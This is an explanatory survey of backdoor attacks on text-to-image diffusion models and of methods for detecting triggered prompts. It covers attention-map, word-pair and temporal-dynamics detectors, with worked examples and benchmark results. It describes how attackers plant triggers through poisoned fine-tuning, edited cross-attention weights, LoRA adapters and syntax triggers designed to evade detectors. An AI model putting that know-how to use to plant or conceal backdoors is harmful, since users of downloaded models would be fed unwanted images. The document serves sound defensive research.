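# Detecting Backdoors in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models

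## How a text-to-image model is backdoored and what a defender can see

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, the trigger is usually in the prompt and may be an odd character, a word, a phrase or a particular word order. The content that the attacker wants the model to draw in response is the target. When the trigger is absent, the model draws what the user asked for about as well as a copy without the backdoor would.

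Text-to-image models cost too much for most people to train, so users download them from public repositories such as Hugging Face and Civitai, where attackers can distribute altered copies. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) introduced the first backdoor attack on a text-to-image model. It describes an attacker who takes a genuine model, alters one component and republishes the result at an address that resembles the original. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an account named "runwaym1", ending in the numeral one, that passes for the real publisher "runwayml". The victim may later type the trigger by accident, if it is an ordinary phrase, or a malicious prompt-writing tool may insert it. The model may then produce violent or sexual images that the user never asked for, or it may change the image less conspicuously. One of the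 backdoors in *EvilEdit* turns stop signs into speed-limit signs, which would be dangerous if someone used the images to train a traffic-sign classifier.

### From prompt to image

A diffusion model learns from damaged pictures. Its developers add random noise to training images, step by step, until nothing of the picture survives, and train a neural network to predict the noise. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, write the damaged image at step t as

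x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from nearly one to nearly zero as t grows. Training minimises ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², the squared gap between the noise that went in and the noise that the network predicts. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes some of that, and repeats. Each repetition is a denoising step, and a typical run in this literature has 50.

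Almost all the experiments on text triggers use Stable Diffusion, mostly version 1.4. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides the model into a text encoder, an image autoencoder and a denoising network known as a U-Net. The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a marker at each end, pads the list to a fixed length of 77 and turns every token into a vector, its embedding. The U-Net then removes noise in steps from a compressed version of the image, the latent. At each step it takes in the noisy latent, the step number and the embeddings. After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder expands the latent into pixels.

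At each step the U-Net in fact makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The software combines them as

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅))

where z_t is the noisy latent, c the prompt's embeddings, ∅ the empty prompt and s a number, at least one, that sets how strictly the image follows the text. The bracketed difference is the prompt's contribution at that step.

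The embeddings reach the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. There, every location in the forming image supplies a query vector, and every token supplies a key vector and a value vector. Learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V produce them: the rows of Q come from the image, and the rows of K and V come from the text. The layer computes

M = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

and passes on the product MV. The entry of QKᵀ for a given location and token measures how well the query matches the key. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of those vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns the scores at each location into positive weights that add up to one across the tokens. Each location therefore receives a weighted mixture of the tokens' values.

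*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "blonde man with glass near beach" as an illustration. The column of M for "beach" holds one weight for every location. Arranged on the image's grid, which is 16 by 16 in the paper's experiments, these weights form the cross-attention map for "beach". The map is bright where sand and sea are forming and dim over the man. The six words and two end markers make eight tokens, and a 50-step run produces 51 sets of maps, so a defender has 408 maps to examine for this prompt.

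Two properties of these maps matter for detection. First, the weights at each location add up to one, so a trigger strong enough to redirect the picture must take influence from the other tokens. Second, the map of the end-of-sequence (EOS) token tends to behave differently from the map of a noun. CLIP's encoder processes text from left to right, so the EOS token's embedding can draw on every word before it and carries a summary of the whole prompt.

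Zhai and colleagues examined the attention maps of a trigger, an invisible character placed before the sentence "A dog runs across the field", in three backdoored models. In the model whose backdoor pastes a small picture into the corner, the trigger's attention fell on that corner. Where the backdoor turned dogs into cats, it fell on the nose, whiskers and ears, and where the backdoor changed the image's style, it spread over the whole picture. These are illustrations from a single prompt, without supporting measurements, but they make it plausible that a trigger the user cannot see in the text would still be visible inside the model.

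### The five attacks that detectors face

Researchers have tested most detectors on some or all of five attacks, which differ in the form of the trigger and in which part of the model contains the backdoor.

Rickrolling is the oldest of these attacks. Its trigger is a look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin letter. Struppek and colleagues altered only the text encoder, so that it gives a prompt containing the trigger nearly the same embedding as a sentence the attacker chose. The unaltered U-Net then draws what that sentence describes. In their example, a user who asks for boats on a lake gets a picture of the singer Rick Astley. A milder version only adds an attribute or a style to the picture, but researchers usually test detectors on the version that discards the prompt.

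*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) leaves the text encoder unchanged and puts the backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that users load on top of a base model. A trigger word such as "mignneko" in the prompt makes the model generate one fixed image. Because the encoder is frozen, the attack works only when the trigger changes the prompt's embedding enough. The trigger "anonymous" did this for descriptions of celebrity portraits, and the attack worked well on them. It barely changed the embeddings of Pokémon captions, so the backdoored model could not reliably distinguish captions containing the trigger from clean ones.

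In BadT2I, a data-poisoning attack by Zhai and colleagues, the attacker fine-tunes the model on image–text pairs in which the trigger accompanies the wrong content. The trigger is the zero-width space, which is invisible on screen but still reaches the encoder as a token. One version of the attack inserts a patch in the upper left of the image and succeeds on up to 98.8% of triggered prompts. The other two swap an object (up to 73%) or change the style (up to 75.7%). The object version also affects words that were not in its training data. For example, a model that had learned to turn "dog" into a cat also drew a kitten for "puppy".

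EvilEdit, by Wang, Guo and colleagues, needs no training data. It edits the matrices W_K and W_V directly so that a trigger phrase produces almost the same keys and values as the target. The edit changes 2.2% of the model's weights, takes about a second and leaves the rest of the scene as the prompt describes it.

The fifth attack, IBA (2025), also appeared under the title "Trigger without Trace". Its trigger is a sequence of parts of speech rather than a particular word, so "The child at table drew on big paper" activates the backdoor but "The child drew on big paper at table" does not. IBA alters the text encoder, and its training objective includes a term that suppresses the traces earlier detectors relied on.

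Wang, Zhang and colleagues assembled all five attacks into one benchmark, using six trigger and target pairs for each. The table gives one pair per attack.

| Attack | Altered part | Example trigger | Example target | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | An Armenian letter that resembles "o" | "Ducks in a river" | Whole image |
| VillanDiffusion | LoRA adapter | The word "coffee" | One fixed picture | Whole image |
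| BadT2I | Weights fine-tuned on poisoned data | Invisible character before "motorbike" | A bicycle | One object |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices | "tq dog" | A zebra | One object |
| IBA | Text encoder | A set order of parts of speech | "a cat sitting by the lake at sunset" | Whole image |

The last column explains much about which detectors fail on which attacks. When Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion replaces the whole image, the other words in the prompt lose their influence on it, so two triggered prompts about different things yield almost the same picture. A defender can look for this effect in the attention maps or in the images themselves. EvilEdit does not have this effect. The prompt "a photo of tq dog sleeping" still gives a photo of a sleeping animal, and changing the other words still changes the scene. The object version of BadT2I is just as local, and the patch version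 changes only a corner of the image. IBA does not fit this pattern, because it replaces the whole image but its designers trained it to look ordinary inside the model. Scores against "BadT2I" may not be comparable, because one research group may have tested the patch version and another the object version.

### Triggers in the prompt and triggers in the noise

All five attacks above use text triggers. A noise trigger is instead a pattern that the attacker adds to the random noise from which generation starts. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a small white box. The model generates the attacker's image if the noise contains the box and a normal image otherwise. Chou and colleagues used a stop sign as the pattern and a picture of a hat as the target, among other pairs. To exploit such a backdoor, the attacker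 must be able to alter the starting noise, which ordinary image software draws at random. Much of the work on noise triggers concerns models that take no prompt.

Triggers in the prompt and triggers in the noise call for different defences. An attention detector compares the tokens of a prompt with one another, so it cannot pick out a pattern in the noise. Trigger inversion, which means reconstructing an unknown trigger by optimisation or search on the suspect model, is better suited to noise triggers. A noise pattern is a grid of continuous numbers, so a defender can adjust it a little at a time and keep the changes that bring the model closer to suspicious behaviour. Tokens are discrete and cannot be adjusted gradually in this way. Most trigger inversion for diffusion models therefore deals with noise triggers, and success there is weak evidence that the method would find hidden words.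 VillanDiffusion includes attacks of both kinds and appears in tests of both kinds of defence, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone which kind of trigger was tested.

### What the defender holds

Chou and colleagues assume that the victim has the downloaded model and some of its clean training data, and accepts the model if its pictures are good enough. Image quality is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. FID barely changes when a model is backdoored. Zhai and colleagues measured an FID of 12.97 for clean Stable Diffusion and between 12.75 and 13.44 for eight backdoored versions, two of which scored slightly better than the original. A backdoored model looks normal to a defender who tests only ordinary prompts, so detection needs other evidence.

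What a defender can see depends largely on whether they have the model's weights. With the weights, they can run the model and record its attention maps, neuron activations and the noise it predicts at each step. A customer of a hosted image service has only prompts and finished images, and can do little more than vary the wording and compare the results. The company that runs the service has the weights, so it can inspect the model's internals even if it downloaded the model from a third party.

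The data a defender has matters as much. Ordinary prompts are easy to get because public collections such as DiffusionDB hold large numbers of them. A benign-only detector uses only these prompts to learn the model's usual internal response, then flags departures from it. Defenders are less likely to have examples of known attacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained six backdoored models for each of the five attacks. For each attack, they fitted their detector on prompts from four of the models and tested it on prompts from the other two. The test used new triggers and targets but the same attack methods, so defenders should expect lower scores than the headline ones if they face an unpublished method.

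Defences also differ in when they act. Input-level detection checks each prompt for a trigger as it arrives. It can block an attack without identifying the target, but it delays the response to every prompt. Model-level detection checks the model itself for a backdoor before any triggered prompt has arrived. The check runs only once, and the defender can discard the model if it finds a backdoor. But the trigger is still unknown at that point, so the defender must either search for it or find some trace that the backdoor leaves while dormant.

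### Reading the scores

Suppose an attacker submits five triggered prompts and four of them produce the target, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 80%. Suppose also that a detector gives those four successful prompts suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives four benign prompts scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so calculating it requires no threshold. Here the triggered prompt scores higher in thirteen of the sixteen possible pairs, so the AUROC is 81%. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

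The F1 score, unlike the AUROC, depends on a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags four prompts, three of which are triggered. Its precision (the share of flagged prompts that are triggered) and its recall (the share of triggered prompts that it flags) are both 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is also 75%. At a threshold of 0.85, the detector flags only one prompt, which is triggered. Precision rises to 100%, but recall drops to 25% and F1 to 40%. At 0.95 it flags nothing and F1 is zero, although the AUROC is still 81%. The two scores can differ even more in real results. The benchmark by Wang, Zhang and colleagues includes an AUROC above 90% with an F1 below 1%. In such a case, the detector's signal separates triggered prompts from clean ones well, but its threshold, carried over from other attacks, is wrong for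 this one.

The example leaves out the fifth triggered prompt, which failed to produce the target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also exclude such failures, keeping a triggered prompt only if two separate image–text models both score the picture as closer to the target than to the prompt. This is reasonable because a failed trigger does no harm, but their detection scores therefore don't measure how often the attack works. ASR is also a loose measure for image generators. Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise tampered pictures, whereas Chou and colleagues counted a success when the pixels were close enough to the target image. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a success rate could easily capture the behaviour, so they also compared text embeddings. An ASR of 75% in one paper and 80% in another may not reflect a real difference between the attacks.

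Most of these tests use equal numbers of triggered and benign prompts (6,500 of each in the benchmark of Wang, Zhang and colleagues), which inflates precision. At the 0.5 threshold, the detector in the example wrongly flags one benign prompt in four. If only one prompt in a thousand carried a trigger, the same detector would still have an AUROC of 81%, but it would raise about 250 false alarms for every 1,000 prompts, and fewer than one flagged prompt in 300 would be a real attack.

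## Detecting triggers from attention maps that resemble one another

A trigger that replaces the whole picture has to override the other words in the prompt. The first detectors of triggered prompts for text-to-image models looked for signs of this in the cross-attention maps. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared maps for the prompt "blonde man with glasses near beach" with and without a trigger. Without one, each word's map had its own shape and followed the part of the picture that the word described. With the VillanDiffusion trigger "latte" or a Rickrolling look-alike character in the prompt, all the words' maps had much the same shape. The paper calls this the assimilation phenomenon, because the trigger seems to make the other tokens' maps resemble its own.

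Their explanation is that the trigger must suppress the other tokens to force fixed content into the picture, but this is an intuition they did not derive. Both attacks they studied replace the whole image. Later researchers found backdoors that do not produce assimilation, so assimilation is better understood as a sign of certain attacks than of backdoors in general.

### Measuring how far the maps differ

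T2IShield includes two detectors based on assimilation. The simpler one is called Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT). It averages each token's map over the 50 denoising steps, which leaves one map M⁽ⁱ⁾ for each of the L tokens. It then averages these maps over the tokens to get a mean map M̄, and computes

F = (1/L) Σᵢ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖_F

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, so F is the average distance between a token's map and the mean map. F is small if the maps all look alike.

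Consider two tokens on a grid of two by two, with each map rescaled so that its four entries add up to one. In an ordinary prompt, one token might attend only to the top left corner and the other only to the bottom right:

[[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

The mean map is [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]]. Each map differs from it by 0.5 in two places, so each distance is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.707, and F is 0.707. In a triggered prompt, the two maps might be

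[[0.6, 0.1], [0.1, 0.2]] and [[0.5, 0.1], [0.1, 0.3]]

For the second pair, the mean map is [[0.55, 0.1], [0.1, 0.25]], each map differs from it by 0.05 in two entries, and F is 0.071. These maps are a tenth as far apart as those in the first pair.

FTT flags a prompt as triggered if F is below 2.5. This threshold is for full-sized maps, which are on a different scale from the toy values. On a 16 by 16 grid, an F of 2.5 means that a token's weight at a typical location differs from the average token's weight by about 0.16.

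Wang and colleagues plotted F for 3,000 benign and 3,000 triggered prompts. The triggered prompts had lower values overall, but the two groups overlapped considerably. The triggered prompts formed two peaks, a lower one for Rickrolling and a higher one, closer to the benign prompts, for VillanDiffusion. The gap between the peaks seems to come from differences in brightness, which affect F as well as differences in shape do. A Rickrolling trigger makes the other tokens' maps match its own in both shape and brightness, whereas a VillanDiffusion trigger makes the shapes match but leaves some maps brighter than others, which keeps F higher.

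### Measuring the pattern of the differences

F measures how much the maps differ but not how they differ. Two prompts can have the same F even if one prompt's maps vary in a single respect and the other's vary in many. The other T2IShield detector, Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA), keeps more of this information.

CDA starts from the same averaged maps and flattens each one into a list of numbers, one per location. Most of these numbers are close to zero, so CDA shortens the lists with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Each token is then described by a vector Sᵢ of 20 numbers. From these vectors, CDA computes the covariance matrix

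C = (1/(L − 1)) Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)ᵀ

where S̄ is the mean vector. The entries on the diagonal give the variance of the tokens in each direction, and the other entries show which directions vary together. The matrix is 20 by 20 however long the prompt is, so CDA can compare prompts of different lengths.

Covariance matrices are awkward to classify directly. Their eigenvalues cannot be negative, so they occupy a curved region within the space of all matrices, and straight-line distances between them can mislead. CDA therefore takes the matrix logarithm. It decomposes C into UΣUᵀ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and computes

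log C = U log(Σ) Uᵀ

This converts ratios between variances into differences, so a fall in variance from 0.1 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 10 to 1. Ordinary linear methods then work well enough.

The last step is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It is fitted to labelled examples of benign and triggered prompts to find a line on which the two groups are far apart and each is compact. CDA projects a new prompt's matrix onto that line and classifies the prompt by where it falls. In the plots by Wang and colleagues, the two groups overlapped much less on this line than on F, and the triggered prompts formed one peak instead of two.

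Both detectors need access to the model's weights. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, FTT's calculations take 9.4 milliseconds per prompt and CDA's take 11.7. But both detectors average the maps over all 50 steps, so they cannot classify a prompt until the model has finished the image, which took 14 seconds on an older RTX 3080. A service that was going to generate the image anyway loses almost no time and can withhold the image if the detector flags the prompt, but it cannot avoid the computation needed to generate it.

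### Results on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion

Wang and colleagues used each of the two attacks to plant eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They fitted the detectors on 3,000 triggered prompts, which contained eight of the sixteen triggers, and 3,000 benign prompts from DiffusionDB. The test set was the same size but used the other eight triggers, different targets and different benign prompts.

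FTT reached an F1 of 95.0% on Rickrolling and 78.0% on VillanDiffusion. CDA was slightly worse on Rickrolling (90.8%) but better on VillanDiffusion (86.9%), which gave it a higher average (88.9% against 86.5%). FTT scored low on VillanDiffusion because of false alarms. It caught 95.8% of the triggered prompts, but its precision was only 66.1%, so about a third of the prompts it flagged were harmless, compared with about a fifth for CDA.

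The test triggers and targets were new, so the detectors could not have succeeded by memorising them. But they still depended on examples of the attack methods. A threshold of 2.5 gave the best average F1 across Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, and LDA's line was fitted to data that included triggered prompts from both attacks. A defender can refit either detector without knowing the suspect model's trigger, but needs triggered prompts from known attacks, which they can produce by planting backdoors in their own copies of the model.

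An appendix to *T2IShield* reports how well the detector performs when it has seen only one of the two attacks. The table gives F1 scores for each combination.

| Detector | Fitted on | F1 on Rickrolling (%) | F1 on VillanDiffusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| FTT | VillanDiffusion | 94.7 | 76.9 |
| FTT | Both | 95.0 | 78.0 |
| CDA | Rickrolling | 93.0 | 79.0 |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | 79.7 | 81.5 |
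| CDA | Both | 90.8 | 86.9 |

FTT makes different errors on VillanDiffusion depending on where its threshold was fitted, although its similar F1 scores make it seem to transfer almost perfectly. With a threshold fitted on Rickrolling, it missed 29% of VillanDiffusion prompts. With one fitted on VillanDiffusion itself, it missed under 2%, but its precision fell from 86.4% to 63.3%. CDA learns more from its examples than FTT does, and it transferred less well in one direction. After fitting on VillanDiffusion alone, it missed about a third of Rickrolling prompts.

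Wang and colleagues call these results promising, which is fair for a pair of attacks that modify different parts of the model. But both attacks replace the whole image and produce assimilation, so the test could not show how well the detectors would work on a backdoor that does neither.

### Backdoors that leave the other words alone

Wang and colleagues, from the same research group, ran that harder test in 2025. In their benchmark of five attacks, they used FTT with its original threshold of 2.5 and CDA with an LDA model trained in advance.

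| Attack | FTT F1 (%) | FTT AUROC (%) | CDA F1 (%) | CDA AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.9 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 80.0 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 95.8 |
| EvilEdit | 7.8 | 57.1 | 1.7 | 64.5 |
| BadT2I (object version) | 22.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| IBA | 0.7 | 94.1 | 0.0 | 81.5 |

The detectors did as well as before on the two older attacks but missed nearly all triggered prompts on the three newer ones. CDA's F1 of 1.7% on EvilEdit corresponds to catching roughly one triggered prompt in a hundred, and it caught none on BadT2I and IBA.

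The AUROC column shows two kinds of failure. FTT separates IBA prompts from benign ones well (94.1%), although *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports only 40.9% for the same detector and attack. If the higher figure is right, IBA's training reduces assimilation without removing it, and a threshold of 2.5 is too low for this attack. A defender cannot tell from the Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion examples how much higher the threshold should be.

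On EvilEdit and BadT2I, by contrast, the signal is weak. FTT can adjust only its threshold, and no threshold would make it a useful detector at an AUROC of 57%. CDA might improve if LDA were trained on EvilEdit prompts, since a different line might separate the groups better, but that would require examples of the attack it had failed to detect.

This weakness follows from how EvilEdit works. The edited matrices produce nearly the same output for "tq dog" as for "zebra", so the prompt "a photo of tq dog sleeping" has roughly the same effect on the U-Net as the ordinary prompt "a photo of a zebra sleeping". One attention map covers the animal, and the others cover whatever they usually would. The attacker wants a zebra instead of a dog and has no reason to suppress "photo" or "sleeping". Suppressing them would make the attack easier to notice, because the rest of the picture would no longer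 match the prompt.

FTT and CDA also use only the maps, not the words that produced them. If the maps for "tq dog" were identical to those for "zebra", no calculation on the maps alone could distinguish the triggered prompt from an ordinary request for a zebra. The edit is not perfect, which may be why the AUROCs are slightly above 50%. Much the same reasoning applies to the object version of BadT2I.

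Other groups have reached the same conclusion. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *PEPPER* that assimilation does not appear in EvilEdit or in a backdoor based on Textual Inversion, a technique for teaching a model a new word from a few pictures. In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that the trigger dominates the prompt, without using attention maps. They masked one ordinary word in each of 500 triggered prompts and measured how much the proportion of strongly active neurons changed. In models with Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion backdoors, the proportion hardly changed, which is consistent with that assumption. In models with BadT2I or EvilEdit backdoors, it changed, so the ordinary words were still influencing the model.

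Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, argue that a detector tied to one abnormal pattern, such as assimilation, will generalise poorly, because different attacks disturb the model in different places and at different stages of generation. The results for EvilEdit and BadT2I support this argument in the case of assimilation.

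### Checking each word's effect on the objects in the prompt

If a backdoor changes only one object, a detector can look for the change in the words that name objects. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* with a method called GrainPS. They distinguish universal backdoors, which impose a target on the whole image, from class-specific backdoors, which alter one kind of object. GrainPS assumes only that the trigger disturbs some of the object words in the prompt, which was true of both kinds in their tests.

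GrainPS examines the keys and values that the cross-attention layers compute from the text, rather than the attention maps. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" produce similar keys and values, because the adjective changes the meaning only a little. In an EvilEdit model whose trigger is "beautiful cat", the keys and values for that phrase are far from those for "cat". Xu and colleagues call this semantics misalignment.

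The software tags every word in the prompt by part of speech to pick out the object words. It then pairs each word with each object word, so a prompt with ten words and three object words gives thirty pairs. For each pair, it runs the combination and the object word separately through the text encoder and the projection matrices. It measures the cosine similarity between the two results in each cross-attention layer and averages over the layers. The calculation requires no denoising steps.

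A low similarity is not suspicious in itself, because some harmless words change the meaning of a noun a great deal. A motorcycle store is not much like a store in general. GrainPS therefore makes the same comparison with BERT, a separate language model that the attacker has not altered, and subtracts BERT's similarity from that of the image model:

SA = Sim_CA − Sim_text

This is the semantics alignment score. As an invented example, suppose the image model gives a similarity of 0.5 for both "motorcycle store" and "store" and "beautiful cat" and "cat". If BERT gives 0.7 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second, the scores are −0.2 and −0.4. The difference in meaning that BERT measures partly explains the first pair's low similarity in the image model. But BERT's similarity for the second pair is high, so the large shift inside the image model is suspicious.

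A pair counts against a word if its score falls below a threshold t. Xu and colleagues set t by scoring pairs from 1,000 clean captions and averaging the lowest 5% of the scores, which gave −0.29. They needed no triggered examples, so GrainPS is a benign-only detector, unlike FTT and CDA. Setting t also takes little data, since ten captions gave −0.291 and ten thousand gave −0.276.

Some clean pairs fall below a threshold set in this way, and a long prompt contains many pairs. GrainPS therefore counts the low-scoring pairs that include each word, counting a pair twice if its words are adjacent in the prompt. If a word's total exceeds a limit, which Xu and colleagues set at 2, GrainPS flags the prompt and identifies that word as the likely trigger. T2IShield uses a separate procedure to locate the trigger before trying to erase its effect.

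Xu and colleagues tested GrainPS on four attacks, with six backdoored models for each. Every model received 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts. One of the attacks, Personalization, uses techniques such as Textual Inversion to attach a new object to a phrase, so that, for example, "beautiful cat" produces a backpack.

| Attack | T2IShield F1 (%) | GrainPS F1 (%) | GrainPS precision (%) | GrainPS recall (%) |
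|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 87.7 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 94.5 |
| VillanDiffusion | 73.7 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 92.0 |
| Personalization | 20.4 | 88.4 | 91.0 | 86.9 |
| EvilEdit | 36.0 | 86.9 | 84.0 | 90.6 |

GrainPS did better than T2IShield on all four attacks, with the largest gains on the two that change a single object. T2IShield did worse than chance on EvilEdit. Its precision of 47.2% and recall of 33.0% imply that it flagged roughly 37% of the clean prompts but only 33% of the triggered ones. The same calculation suggests that it flagged nearly half of the clean prompts on VillanDiffusion.

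GrainPS also raised many false alarms on EvilEdit, flagging about one clean prompt in six. A public image service could hardly block that many honest requests, though it might send them for a slower second check. On Rickrolling, the false-alarm rate was below 1%. GrainPS took 11.8 seconds per prompt, compared with 13.1 for T2IShield, so it saved little time in this test even though its score does not depend on the generated image.

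Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to measure each one's contribution. Without the counting rule, a single low-scoring pair was enough to flag a prompt, and F1 on EvilEdit dropped from 83.6% (slightly below the score in the main results) to 73.7%. Without the BERT correction, it dropped to 79.4%. Neither change lowered F1 on Rickrolling by much more than one percentage point. Both parts therefore matter most for backdoors that alter one object, whose effect on a word is easier to confuse with an ordinary change of meaning.

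The tests did not include BadT2I or IBA, and GrainPS would probably struggle to detect IBA. GrainPS examines words two at a time, outside their sentence, but IBA's trigger depends on the structure of the whole prompt. No pair should therefore activate the backdoor or show the misalignment that GrainPS measures. The same would be true of any trigger that requires three or more words together, such as a complete sentence. GrainPS requires no knowledge of the trigger's wording or the target, but it relies on the trigger fitting within a pair of words.

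## Detecting triggers from how attention changes during generation

FTT and CDA average each token's attention map over all 50 denoising steps, which discards information about when attention changes. In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), a detector that uses this information, in the same paper as their benchmark of five attacks. Its two versions, DAA-I and DAA-S, both measure how quickly the EOS token's map changes in the first few steps, compared with the maps of the other tokens.

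### Why the EOS token, and why the early steps

In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) had already shown that the EOS token and the early steps strongly influence what ordinary models draw. They swapped the EOS embeddings within 1,000 pairs of prompts, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to draw what the new EOS embedding described rather than what the prompt's words described. They also found that the overall shape of an image forms in the first few steps, and that the text has little influence afterwards.

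In *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated images from 1,000 captions in 25 steps each and measured how much the cross-attention changed from one step to the next. The change fell close to zero within five to ten steps. So if a trigger affects how attention changes, most of the evidence should be in the early steps.

Wang and colleagues compared 1,500 Rickrolling prompts with 1,500 benign ones. At each step, they computed the change in the EOS token's map and subtracted the average change in the other tokens' maps. They reduced the results to two dimensions and plotted the average path for each group. The path for triggered prompts had shorter steps, meaning the EOS token's map changed more slowly relative to the others.

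Their explanation is that attention normally starts on the EOS token and shifts to the important words as the image forms, but that this shift is slower in a backdoored model because it has learned to impose a particular pattern. None of their experiments tests this interpretation directly. Because the measure is relative, a low value could also mean that the other tokens' maps are changing faster than usual. The explanation is most plausible for triggers that replace the whole image, since the words then have little effect on it. It is harder to see why a trigger that swaps a dog for a zebra would keep attention on the EOS token.

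### DAA-I: comparing speeds of change

DAA-I starts by measuring how far each token's map moves between one step and the next. For token i at step t, this is

v_i(t) = ‖M_i(t+1) − M_i(t)‖_F

using the same Frobenius norm as FTT. The detector then subtracts the mean speed of all the other tokens, v̄(t), from the speed of the EOS token, and adds up the differences over a few early steps:

DAA-I = Σ_t [v_EOS(t) − v̄(t)]

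In the published settings, t runs from 3 to 5. DAA-I flags a prompt if the sum is at or below 0.00048.

The following example uses invented numbers. The prompt is "dog", which gives three tokens: the beginning token, "dog" and EOS. The grid is two by two. Between maps 3 and 4, the EOS token's weight falls from 0.10 to 0.06 at all four locations, so its speed is √(4 × 0.04²) = 0.08. The weights at each location must add up to one, so the other tokens gain what EOS loses. "Dog" gains 0.03 at each location and the beginning token gains 0.01, which gives speeds of 0.06 and 0.02. The mean of these two speeds is 0.04, and the EOS token's speed exceeds it by 0.04. The table continues the calculation for two more steps and adds a triggered prompt of the same length.

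| Prompt | Maps compared | Beginning token | "Dog" | EOS | EOS minus mean of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3 and 4 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | +0.04 |
| Benign | 4 and 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | +0.03 |
| Benign | 5 and 6 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
| Triggered | 3 and 4 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Triggered | 4 and 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Triggered | 5 and 6 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

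The benign prompt scores +0.09 and passes, but the triggered prompt scores −0.06, so DAA-I flags it. In the triggered rows, most of the weight that "dog" gains comes from the beginning token, and the EOS token's map hardly changes. Yi and colleagues found that the beginning token holds more than 0.9 of the attention weight on average, although it comes before every word and so carries no information about the prompt.

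Real scores are much smaller than these, but a positive score still means that the EOS token's map changed faster than average, and a negative score means that it changed more slowly. The real threshold is almost zero, so DAA-I in effect classifies prompts by the sign of their score. Wang and colleagues plotted scores for 5,700 triggered and 5,700 benign prompts, and most of the triggered ones were below zero and most of the benign ones above it.

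### DAA-S: letting the maps influence one another

DAA-I compares each map only with its own earlier version. DAA-S also takes account of how the maps resemble one another. It treats them as the nodes of a graph in which every pair is connected, and gives each connection a weight based on the distance d_ij between the two maps:

W_ij = (d_max − d_ij) / (d_max − d_min)

The most similar pair of maps gets a weight of one and the least similar pair gets zero. Because of this rescaling, the weights would stay the same if all the distances between maps shrank by the same factor, so DAA-S does not measure assimilation the way FTT does.

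Each token also gets a number x_i, called its state, which changes over time. With all the states collected in a vector X, the state equation is

dX/dt = FX + cAX

F is a diagonal matrix of negative numbers γ_i. The off-diagonal entries of A are the weights W_ij, and each diagonal entry is minus the sum of the weights in its row. For a single token, the equation becomes

dx_i/dt = γ_i x_i + c Σ_j W_ij (x_j − x_i)

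The first term pulls the token's state towards zero. The second term, the coupling, pulls it towards the states of tokens with similar maps. Wang and colleagues set the coupling strength c to 1, and γ to −10 for the EOS token and −1 for every other token.

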